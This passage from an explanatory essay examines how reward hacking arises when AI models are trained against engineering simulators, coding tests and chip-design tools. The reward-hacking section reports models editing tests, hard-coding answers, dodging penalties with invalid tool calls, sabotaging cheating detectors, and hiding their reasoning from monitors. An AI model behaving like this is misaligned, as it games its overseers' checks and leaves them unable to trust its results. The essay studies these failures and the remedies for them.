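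2. Software divides the part into thousands or millions of small blocks, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. The result is the mesh.
3. The analyst enters the stiffness and strength of the material, fixes the nodes where bolts hold the part, and applies forces to others. Each combination of forces is a load case.
4. The solver finds the displacement of every node from K u = F. Here F lists the forces on the nodes, u lists the unknown displacements, and K describes how strongly each node resists movement, given the material and the shape.
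5. The software works out how much each element has stretched, converts that into stress (force per unit area), and compares the result with the limit.

Errors can enter at each step. The software treats displacement as varying simply within each element, so large elements flatten sharp peaks in stress. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the theoretical stress is infinite, so the computed value keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. Material data usually come from a catalogue, while the real part may have a weak weld or a bubble in the casting. A bolt modelled as rigid gives a little in reality. The simplest form of the equation holds only while the material springs back, so it becomes inaccurate once the material starts to yield.

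This is why Machine Design's *Crunching the Numerics* (2025) describes reliable simulation as work for experienced analysts. A run can take hours or days, any change to the shape means repeating the process, and companies mostly use simulation to check nearly finished designs. Faster simulations tend to be less accurate, but RL needs many thousands of runs, which pushes developers towards them. To save time, the simulation industry trains neural networks on tens to thousands of past simulations to predict the results of new ones. Altair, a simulation company, advertises speeds 1,000 times those of ordinary solvers. Such a network adds its own errors to those of the simulator it learned from, and these added errors are likely to be largest on designs unlike its training examples, which is where optimisers tend to search.

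Software can also do the analyst's job, as Son, Park and colleagues showed in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026). They wrote 50 engineering briefs, each with limits that a program can check. One is for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, with a maximum stress of 246.7 megapascals (MPa), at most 25 mm of movement near the driver's helmet, and a safety factor of 1.5 against buckling in a rollover. The grader meshes the submitted design, applies loads from a prepared template, runs the free solver CalculiX and compares the output with the limits.

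Over ten rounds of feedback, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met every requirement on 9 of the 50 briefs. Son and colleagues compared the failing and passing versions. In three cases (a prosthetic leg and two building structures), the physics had mostly been fine, and the grader had failed the design because labels were missing, such as the name it uses to look up the mass. Such a grader can therefore reject good work. In two other cases, the model replaced detailed geometry with a simpler body that the software could mesh easily. For a launcher, this lowered the computed stress enough to pass. The simpler launcher may be a better design or just easier to simulate, and a pass doesn't show which.

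The model also labels the surfaces where the template's loads and supports attach, so it controls part of the set-up used to grade it. Son and his co-authors did not train the models or look for cheating, and they don't report that any model took advantage of this, but heavy training pressure would give a model a reason to.

### Musk's claim about crash tests

According to Metacast's transcript of the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, Musk said that Tesla's crash simulations match reality so closely that when a physical test gives a different result, "you assume that the test article" (the crashed car) "is wrong". He gave no error figures to support this.

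The claim could be true for the cars Tesla makes. A carmaker repeatedly crashes similar structures, corrects the simulation after each test, and changes the next car only moderately, so when a test and the simulation disagree, it is reasonable to suspect a bad weld or a misplaced sensor first. But the claim is about cars that Tesla's engineers designed and that were similar to ones they had already crashed. It has little bearing on designs that a model finds by searching for a high simulated score.

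Blaming the test car by default also removes the only evidence that could reveal a fault in the simulator. Later in the same talk, Musk said that reality is the ultimate judge, which is hard to reconcile with discounting a crash whenever it contradicts the simulator.

Tesla's crash simulations have no public record comparable to the one for aircraft simulations. Since 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has run workshops in which companies, government laboratories and universities simulate the same aircraft shape and compare the results with wind-tunnel measurements. Simulating air flowing over a wing is a different problem from simulating a car crash, so these results can't refute Musk's claim. But they show how accurate simulation gets after decades of expert work and where it becomes unreliable.

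### What the aircraft workshops found

Computational fluid dynamics divides the air around an object into cells. The solver balances the mass, momentum and energy entering and leaving every cell, then repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. Turbulence is the main difficulty, because the smallest swirls in the air are far smaller than any cell that is practical to compute. The standard method, RANS, computes only the average flow and approximates the effect of the swirls with a set of formulas called a turbulence model. Scale-resolving methods compute the larger swirls directly and approximate only the small ones, which takes much more computation.

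The early results were poor. In the first drag workshop, 18 participants using 14 programs differed by 270 drag counts at the same lift (Vassberg et al., 2010). A drag count is a difference of 0.0001 in the drag coefficient, the standard measure of drag adjusted for size and speed. The disagreement was about as large as the total drag of the wing and body in the 2022 workshop.

By then, drag predictions had improved for aircraft in normal cruise. *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* (Keye, Brodersen and Melber-Wilkending, 2024) reports that refining the mesh from about 12 million to 165 million points lowered the computed drag by only 3.5 counts. Three turbulence models gave 269.9, 271.4 and 274.6 counts, a range of less than 2%. *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* (Tinoco and Keye) reports that computed drag compared well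 with the tests across all 18 teams and 33 submissions.

The simulations stop agreeing where the air stops following the surface of the wing, which aerodynamicists call separation. After Tinoco and Keye shifted all the results to start from a common point, the simulations were practically identical up to a lift coefficient of about 0.57. Beyond that, shock waves on the wing began to cause separation, and at the steepest angle the results differed by 0.05 in lift and 0.043 in pitching moment, the tendency of the nose to rise or drop. Pilots' safety depends on predicting the angle at which this tendency suddenly changes. In the previous workshop, only five solutions matched the measurements past that angle, according to AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2024). A few submissions in 2022 matched the measurements at high angles very well, and the organisers asked why.

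A simulation at the German aerospace centre DLR, where Keye works, gave a definite but wrong answer. With one turbulence model, the computed lift fell abruptly between 3.75 and 4 degrees angle of attack because a region of separated air grew where the wing meets the body. The wind-tunnel data showed no sign of this. Keye and colleagues attributed the error to the turbulence model, which leaves out an effect that matters in corners. Scatter of this kind was still unexplained when the AIAA planned its eighth drag workshop for June 2026, and AIAA's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) lists a working group devoted to finding its source.

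Landing is harder to simulate than cruise because the wing's slats and flaps are out and much of the airflow is close to separating. The important number is the maximum lift before the wing stalls. AIAA's *Committee Summary* (2024) of the fifth high-lift workshop gives the scatter among submissions near maximum lift, defined as 2√3 times the standard deviation of the lift coefficient.

| Aircraft shape | RANS | Hybrid of RANS and scale-resolving | Scale-resolving with a model near the wall |
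|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, body and slats | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| With flaps | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| With flaps and engine housings | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On a wing with a maximum lift coefficient of 2.4, a scatter of 0.47 is about a fifth of the total. The organisers concluded that there is always some scatter when teams use different programs and methods, and that it is "not going away over time". Adding flaps reduced agreement more than adding any other part.

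These errors come from more than one source. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews the first four meetings. At the 2017 workshop, only 6 of 19 programs fully reproduced the reference answer for a standard turbulence model on a simple test case, so most were not yet running correctly. By 2022, all but two submissions came acceptably close on a similar exercise. The verified programs still disagreed on the whole aircraft, possibly because even their finest meshes were too coarse. Near stall, the answer could also depend on the starting point of the calculation. Solvers that started from undisturbed air sometimes got stuck on a solution with far too much separation, and starting from a finished solution at a lower angle of attack sometimes avoided this.

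RANS simulations that got the maximum lift about right usually did so by accident. They predicted too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the body, and the two errors offset each other. An engineer can see these errors in the flow pattern, but if the reward depends only on the lift figure, the AI is rewarded despite them.

In May 2025 NASA held a workshop to assess its effort to predict maximum lift to within 5%. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports wide agreement that scale-resolving methods had made substantial progress. It also reports that nobody had yet shown a true prediction on a representative new high-lift shape that the field had not already used to check its programs. The results of the AIAA's high-lift workshops were no longer really "blind", since teams now spend a year beforehand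 comparing notes. Optimising a design with scale-resolving tools was "not currently possible", mainly because of the computation required. Anyone who trains a model on simulated aerodynamics would therefore have to rely on methods that need less computation, which are the least accurate near stall.

The workshop results also give some support to premise 3. Simulations predict differences between two similar cases better than they predict absolute values, and the usual form of RL compares attempts at the same problem with each other. If a simulator understates the drag of eight wings by the same 5 counts, subtracting the group average removes the error. Comparing attempts does not remove the error when the reward is a pass or a fail against a fixed limit. It also fails near stall, where simulations in the first high-lift workshop clearly overstated the effect of changing the flap angle.

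On this evidence, a simulator can be a good grader of ordinary designs in ordinary conditions but a much worse one near the limits of a design's performance. Training for better performance pushes designs towards those limits.

### Why a search finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose the errors in a simulator's strength estimates average zero and have a standard deviation of 5% of the required load. A designer who simulates one bracket has no reason to expect the estimate to be too high. But if the designer simulates a thousand brackets and builds the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high, because it probably reflects both a strong bracket and an upward error. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

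If the brackets' real strengths and the simulator's errors are independent and both follow bell curves, and the real strengths have a standard deviation of 10%, the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²) = 11.2%. The best of a thousand scores lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 36% above the average bracket. Error accounts for 5² / (10² + 5²), or a fifth, of that lead. The simulator therefore overstates the winner's strength by about 7% of the average bracket's strength, though its average error over all thousand brackets is zero.

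The effect gets worse as training succeeds, because once the model has learned to make good brackets, its attempts resemble each other. Suppose the real strengths now have a standard deviation of only 2%, while the simulator's error still has one of 5%. The best of a thousand attempts scores about 17% above average, but error accounts for 5² / (2² + 5²) = 86% of that lead, so the real gain is only about 2.4%. A training curve would show steady improvement throughout.

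Real simulators are worse than this calculation in that their errors repeat. If a mesh hides stress at tight corners, it does so every time. RL averages out luck over thousands of groups of attempts, but an error that always favours the same feature looks exactly like a good design rule, so the model learns it.

Consider a steel bracket whose arm is 40 mm wide and 10 mm thick and must hold 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a heavy adult, 100 mm from the wall. The bending stress where the arm meets the wall plate is

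σ = 6FL / (bt²) = (6 × 1,000 × 100) / (40 × 10²) = 150 MPa,

where F is the force, L its distance from the wall, b the width and t the thickness. The inner corner has a rounding of 2 mm radius. Corners concentrate stress, and suppose that this one multiplies it by 1.8, which gives 270 MPa. The steel yields at 250 MPa, and because the load comes and goes, the requirement is that stress stay below 250 everywhere. The bracket should fail.

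Now suppose the simulator uses elements 5 mm across. They are too large to follow a 2 mm curve, so the computed peak stress comes out at, say, 210 MPa, and the bracket passes. If the model then tries a 1 mm rounding, which uses slightly less steel, the real stress rises to perhaps 330 MPa while the computed figure hardly changes. If the reward includes a bonus for low weight, the more dangerous bracket scores higher, and training moves the model towards sharper and sharper corners.

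A finer mesh fixes that problem but doesn't add a missing load case. Suppose the grader checks only a downward load. The model can replace the flat arm with a thin blade standing on edge, 4 mm thick and 40 mm deep. The downward load now causes a stress of about 94 MPa, and the arm weighs 60% less. The simulation is accurate, but a sideways knock of 300 newtons on the end of the arm would cause a stress of 281 MPa and bend the blade permanently. The same knock would have caused about 11 MPa in the original flat arm. The engineer who drew that arm may never have thought about sideways knocks, because any arm of the usual shape survives them. Requirements written for human designers leave out much that those designers do anyway, so a search over designs can produce parts that meet the requirements but fail in use.

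### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The sharp-cornered bracket and the degenerate machines that models have built in BesiegeField, an environment based on a construction game, are both examples, and neither requires an intention to cheat. Most of the direct evidence comes from programming, where a model can often read and edit the files used to grade it. Typical hacks include changing the tests, writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, and ending the program early in a way that the grader records as a success.

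How often a model hacks its scoring depends heavily on the set-up. In June 2025 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's o3, a model with extensive RL training. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 hacked the scoring in about 30% of runs. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it did so in under 1%. METR thought this was probably because the model could read the code that computed its score in the research tasks.

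ImpossibleBench, a test set from the same year, measures the behaviour more directly. It alters the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Because honest success was impossible, this figure shows how the model behaved when the tests conflicted with the instructions, not how often it cheats on ordinary work.

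Both results are for 2025 models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The effect of cheating on other behaviour may matter more. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model written material about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments from the company's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming rewards. It reasoned about hiding its goals from its developers, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent with tools.

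The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by itself. It does undermine the assumption about premise 3 that a leaky grader merely wastes some training. If the result carries over to engineering, the harm from a faulty simulator could go beyond a few bad brackets, but whether it carries over is unknown. The harm seems to have come from the model learning that it was the kind of system that cheats, and a model that drifts towards tight corners because a mesh is coarse may never represent this as cheating. A model that deliberately attached the load to a convenient surface would be closer to Anthropic's case.

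### Remedies and what they leave

**Hidden tests.** Developers can hide some tests from the model so that it can't edit them or write code to fit them. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero. Son and his co-authors hid their solver files and raw logs and returned only a short report. But the detailed messages that reveal the grader also help a model repair its design. Scores jumped when the researchers' reports began to include the size of each failure and the load case responsible.

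Hiding the grader's files also works better against a model that reads them than against RL itself. RL uses only the score, so if sharp corners score well, training will push the model toward them even if it can't read any of the files. Hidden load cases would catch the thin blade only if whoever wrote them thought to include sideways knocks.

**Several simulators.** A developer can grade each design with different programs, meshes or turbulence models and reward only designs that pass all of them. This catches errors that differ between tools. A 1 mm mesh would expose the bracket's corner, and DLR's false separation disappeared with another turbulence model. Computing time stays manageable if the more accurate tool checks only the best designs from the faster one, but then a good design that the faster tool wrongly rejects is never rechecked.

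Comparing tools does not catch errors they all share, and the workshops show that such errors are common. AIAA's committee found that every RANS submission to the fifth high-lift workshop showed false separation behind the brackets that hold the slats. A vote among those programs would have accepted the error. Tinoco and Keye describe a similar shared fault in cruise, where simulations put too much lift on the rear of the outer wing. The scale-resolving methods that avoided the false separation require too much computation for large-scale training.

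A second model can monitor for cheating by reading another model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that such a monitor caught 95% of the hacks in its tests, against 60% for one that saw only the actions. When the researchers also trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the model isn't trained to avoid being flagged. It can do little about a hack that the model never puts into words, such as a slow drift towards shapes that score well because of errors in the simulation mesh.

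**Physical spot checks.** Building and testing a sample of the designs is the only one of these remedies that can catch errors common to every simulator. Physical tests cost so much more than simulations that the sample will usually be small, and a small sample can miss rare problems. If 1% of passing designs pass only because of a simulator error, a hundred tests have a 37% chance of finding none of them. About 300 tests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

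Physically testing only a small sample of designs also does little to deter a model from exploiting the simulator during training. If a pass in simulation earns a reward of 1, developers test one design in a hundred, and a failed physical test earns a penalty P, then a design that exploits the simulator earns 0.99 − 0.01P on average. The penalty has to exceed 99 for the exploit to earn less than an honest failure, which earns 0. A penalty that large would make training very unstable, since a single test could outweigh a hundred simulated passes. It would also fall on good designs that failed because the part was badly built, which is the possibility Musk had in mind about Tesla's test cars.

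Spot checks are probably more valuable for correcting the simulator than for rewarding the model. Engineers can use each mismatch to adjust the mesh rules or the material data, and the correction applies to every later attempt. The correction is reliable only for designs similar to those they tested, so they have to keep testing as training leads the model to new designs. If the test rig, like the simulation, pulled only downwards, neither a better simulator nor a prototype test would have caught the thin blade.

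## Software and chip design, where tools answer quickly

The case for training AI on engineering problems is strongest in software, where developers have also taken the approach furthest. They test a program on the same kind of machine that will later run it, so there is hardly any gap between the test and real use, whereas a steel bracket can bend even though its simulation passed. Chip design comes next, because engineers write circuits as code and already have tools that check the code long before a factory makes the chip.

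### Why software suits this kind of training

Attempts at software problems need few resources, so developers can run them in large numbers. Cursor, the code-editor company that SpaceX bought, trains its own coding models, called Composer, in virtual machines that imitate a customer's computer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and can start more than 500 a second. At that rate, one cluster could start about 43 million attempts a day. Unlike a wind tunnel, the system can also save a machine's memory partway through an attempt and resume from that point after a breakdown.

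Simulated coding environments also closely match real ones. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give this as one reason why RL works so well on coding compared with robotics. In their experience, the user is the hard part to simulate. Simulating the computer still takes some care. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes work out that it is running on a simulated computer.

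Software also has a large stock of solved problems. Millions of public repositories each hold a project's files and the history of changes to them. When a user reports a fault (an "issue") and a programmer submits a fix (a "pull request"), both stay on record, often with tests the programmer wrote to show that the fix works. Those tests can serve as the grader.

### From a bug report to a training environment

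A training environment is a problem packaged with its tools and its grader, so that a model can attempt it many times. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes how to make such environments in bulk:

1. Collect pairs of issues and pull requests from real projects.
2. Discard poor ones, using fixed rules and a language model, so that only authentic and clearly written issues remain.
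3. Sort the rest into bug fixes, new features, reorganisations of existing code and others, and add any requirement that a solver needs to know. If the tests call a function by a name that the issue never mentions, a correct fix under another name would fail.
4. Run an automatic set-up program that gets each project working on a machine of its own.

The developers ended up with more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages.

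In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), the model receives the issue and a complete copy of the project inside a working machine, and makes its changes. A program then runs the tests, and the attempt earns a reward if they pass. A second model acts as a teacher during training. The training set excludes issues from every repository in SWE-bench, a standard set of test problems drawn from public projects, because the model could otherwise have trained on the problems used to test it. The instructions in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) advise the model to explore the project, write a script that reproduces the error, and run the existing tests before submitting. They also forbid it to edit those tests.

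Cursor has published scores from before and after training. It started from Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued the model's pretraining, mostly on code, and then ran reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, using each task only once.

| Test (% solved, as Cursor measured it) | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
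| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is 73.0, which would leave almost no gain in the last row. The first row shows the largest improvement, on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. Its tasks need a median of 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench sets, and the typical request is only 390 characters long. In one task, a user complains that a job reported failure although its second and third tries had succeeded. The model has to read the logs and trace the fault to a bug in the program that converts the code before it runs. A model that does better on such tasks is more useful to Cursor's customers, but the training tasks also imitated Cursor sessions, so the score is poor evidence about other kinds of work.

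The gains also combine the effects of extra pretraining and RL. Cursor gave three versions of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of extra pretraining, then the same RL. Versions that had become better at predicting code reached higher rewards. So RL did not make written code redundant, and good text seems to have raised what RL could achieve.

On held-out tasks, Cursor found that its model's average score and its best result out of several tries both rose throughout training. A common doubt about RL is that it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, in which case the average would rise but the best result would hardly move. The evidence is Cursor's own chart, but it is what one would expect if graded attempts widen what a model can do.

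Passing the tests is only part of Composer's reward. Cursor also scores coding style and the clarity of messages to the user, and penalises bad habits such as writing a to-do list and abandoning it. A further penalty discourages wasted effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 at x = 3, 4 at x = 8 and 6 at x = 15. Extra effort adds less and less to the penalty as the attempt gets longer, so the model learns to be quick on easy requests without giving up early on hard ones. All of these terms reflect choices people at Cursor made about what good work looks like, which could not have come from a compiler.

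By the next version, the supply of suitable problems had become a concern. During RL the model learned to solve most of its training tasks, so the company selected and generated harder ones as the run went on. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. One method is feature deletion, in which a model removes a working feature from a project that has many tests, leaving the rest intact, and the model in training has to rebuild it until the tests pass. In one such task the model instead recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. The method can turn one well-tested project into many problems, but only ones that somebody has already solved.

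Cursor also trains Composer 2.5 with feedback on individual turns, because a single score spreads blame over a whole attempt, which can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model makes a single call to a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to move closer to those probabilities when the hint is absent, for that turn only. The final reward still covers the whole attempt.

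Outside measurements broadly indicate that the result is a competitive model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. It outperformed Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their lower settings.

### Training on what users do

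Cursor also trains on its customers' behaviour, which fills the gap that Jackson and Trapani's group describe: tests can grade code, but they can't show whether the person wanted it. The simplest case is Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with round numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

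0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward learns to stay quiet when it is less sure than that. The real reward also counts the size of the suggestion.

In September 2025 Cursor's Tab model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect users' reactions to it. Those reactions, like any store of old attempts, go out of date quickly. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). On these figures the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but is not evidence that it wrote better code.

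The signal is crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, so an interruption produces the same reward as a bad suggestion. Such noise mostly averages out over enough requests, but a consistent bias does not. For example, programmers may readily accept code that looks right but has a security hole. In Silver and Sutton's terms, a keypress after two seconds is closer to prejudgement than to a grounded reward.

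For Composer, which carries out whole tasks, Cursor uses longer-lasting signs of satisfaction. Every five hours or so, it gathers billions of tokens from customer sessions, converts customers' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they come from real projects, and an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than one a customer accepted at a glance.

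Models can still game the reward when feedback comes from real users. Cursor at first threw away sessions that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to notice with live users, who complain, than in a simulation, where cheating shows up only as a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. In both of their examples, raising the reward did not improve the model, and in the second, the company found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

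New feedback of this kind arrives every day, but it comes from human judgement rather than an engineering tool, and its volume depends on how many people use the product. A company without a popular editor can't get it.

### Cursor's data in Grok

Grok began training on Cursor's data after SpaceX agreed to buy the company. Musk wrote in June 2026 that Grok 4.5 was built on a 1.5-trillion-parameter model "with Cursor data added in supplemental training" (Free Press Journal, *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the release in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* puts the amount of data at "trillions of tokens", covering both existing software and how developers and AI agents work on it. The model card from SpaceXAI, as xAI has called itself since July, describes the material as anonymised workflow data.

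Trillions of tokens is a lot for one company but little compared with the 300 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate of usable public text. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, adding 5 trillion tokens to that stock would postpone its exhaustion by about a week. If the data helped, it must have been because it shows something that public text doesn't. GitHub's work on a model that predicts a programmer's next edit gives a reason to expect this. GitHub first trained the model on finished pull requests from its own staff, and it did worse than a model without that training. It often left unfinished code unchanged, because a finished change doesn't show the editing that led to it. A company's archive of finished rocket drawings may have the same weakness.

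Cursor describes the data as part of the records used to train the base model, separate from the reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and groups of AI agents built and tested the environment. Many of the problems had to be hard enough that the best existing models failed them.

SpaceXAI again lists supplemental training on Cursor workflow data for Grok 4.6, released on 12 August 2026. The August version of SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) classes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, so the improvement came from the later stages of training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, these included a longer supplemental run with "high-quality engineering data", and RL environments for computer-aided design and for optimising kernels, the small programs that do a computer's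 heaviest calculations. It doesn't give the amount or source of the engineering data, which could be SpaceX's files or more program code. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

Neither announcement gives the exact amount of Cursor data or compares Grok with the same model trained without it, and neither mentions turning customers' reactions into rewards for Grok. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) does confirm that interactions with Grok and the company's other services were used in training, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. CursorBench, the obvious test, was compromised because an old copy of Cursor's own code got into Grok 4.5's training data by accident. This gave the model an advantage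 of unknown size, so the company left that score out.

The later scores don't suggest that the data was decisive. Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51.8%. Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the four models in that comparison on EEBench, a test of electrical engineering, with 64.0% against 56.4% for Fable 5.1 and 53.0% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model and a longer RL run than Grok 4.6, and nothing published separates the effects of those changes from the effect of better data.

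### How tools grade a circuit

Engineers describe a digital chip in a language such as Verilog, usually at register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what data moves between the chip's registers, or small memory stores, at each clock tick. Software converts this code into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout.

Simulation checks the code by running it. A test program, called a testbench, feeds in signals tick by tick and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so passing shows only that the code gave the expected outputs for the inputs tried. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

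Formal equivalence checking avoids testing every input. It uses a logic solver to search for an input that makes a rewritten circuit's output differ from a trusted circuit's. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits always give the same output. This makes the method nearly as good a grader as the proof checker used to train AlphaProof. But it needs a trusted circuit for comparison, so it is better suited to improving existing designs than inventing new ones. The solver can also run out of time on difficult circuits.

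Engineers also judge a correct circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA). Performance here means the longest time a signal takes between two clock ticks. If that is 500 trillionths of a second, the clock can tick at most 2 billion times a second. PPA figures are estimates until the layout is finished, because wire length affects both delay and power.

*ChipSeek* (2025) turns this sequence into a reward. Its grader checks whether the code compiles, then whether it passes every case in the testbench, then whether software can convert it into gates. Finally, it compares the design's power, delay and area with those of a reference design. Grading stops at the first failure, so the slower tools never run on broken code.

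*Alpha-RTL* (2026) adds up the stages with very unequal weights:

r = 0.1 · r(syntax) + 1 · r(function) + 10 · r(PPA), with r(PPA) = M(reference) / M(new) and M = area × delay × power.

If passing the syntax and function checks earns 1 each, a working circuit with the same area and delay as the reference scores 11.1, and one with 10% less area and 5% less delay scores 12.8. The model trains while it works on a single circuit. It receives its previous version of the circuit, the measured figures and a request to get M below a stated number.

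Multiplying the three measures can reward a circuit that is too slow to use. A circuit with half the area and half the power but twice the delay has half the M and scores 21.1, yet it might be useless in a processor with a fixed clock because it runs at half the speed. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) also multiplies the three ratios, but it gives the model a list of the circuits found so far, with their measurements, and instructs it to write one with a different balance of area, power and delay. The aim is to give an engineer a choice of designs, none of which beats another on every measure.

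Industry results are larger in scale and harder to interpret. In Design & Reuse's *Making AI Smarter at Engineering*, Sanjay Bali of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, describes training an open Nvidia model for verification, the work of testing a chip's code. With Synopsys's own agent software, the model used an eleventh of the tokens a leading general model needed and did 11% better at getting tests to cover enough of the chip's behaviour. Both the model and the software around it differed in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

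Bali also relays OpenAI's work with the chipmaker AMD. OpenAI's models rewrote parts of AMD's main graphics processors and improved PPA by up to 14% over versions that engineers had already optimised heavily. Some of the rewrites went into a design that AMD sent for manufacturing. Synopsys's tools checked that each change preserved the circuit's function and measured the gain. This shows that a model can improve a real chip when reliable tools check its proposals, but it does not by itself show that those checks made the model a better designer.

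### Musk's claim about Cadence and Synopsys

In February 2026 Musk extended the idea in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. He said that once a model can operate a computer as a person does, it can run 1,000 or 10,000 copies of programs from Cadence and Synopsys, the leading sellers of chip-design software, at the same time and see what chip each input produces. Eventually, he said, the model will "know what the chip should look like without using any of the tools".

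After enough graded attempts, reinforcement learning should improve the model's first proposal, much as an experienced engineer can sketch a good circuit before running any tools. The model would then need fewer tool runs per design, though a tool would still check the final one.

Replacing the tools entirely requires much more. The model would have to judge correctly whether a design works for every input, but a learned predictor gives only a probability that it does. If it judged each of a chip's 1,000 blocks correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of getting all of them right would be 37%. Predictions of power, delay and area can tolerate some error, but only if it is smaller than the differences between the candidates. Those differences are small on a block that engineers have already optimised, so a search over many candidates would mostly select the predictor's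 mistakes, as it did with the brackets.

Another limit is that tool runs can cover only a tiny fraction of possible designs. A block with 100 independent yes-or-no design choices has about 10³⁰ versions, so 10,000 runs help only as far as their results follow patterns that also hold for the untested versions. Such patterns often hold within one family of circuits, but a new manufacturing process brings gates with different sizes and speeds, and the model would need fresh runs to learn them.

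In recent work on hardware code, the closest thing to a learned substitute for an engineering tool is the reward model in *VERIRL* (2025). Its developers trained a model to score Verilog code because the usual feedback was sparse and noisy, and they report substantial gains in the share of code that compiles and passes its tests. But they keep updating the reward model alongside the model that writes the code, which suggests that a fixed one would not have been enough. The reward model also judges whether code is good and does not replace a tool's measurement of a circuit. The networks that stand in for structural simulators are closer to what Musk described, but they are weakest on unfamiliar designs.

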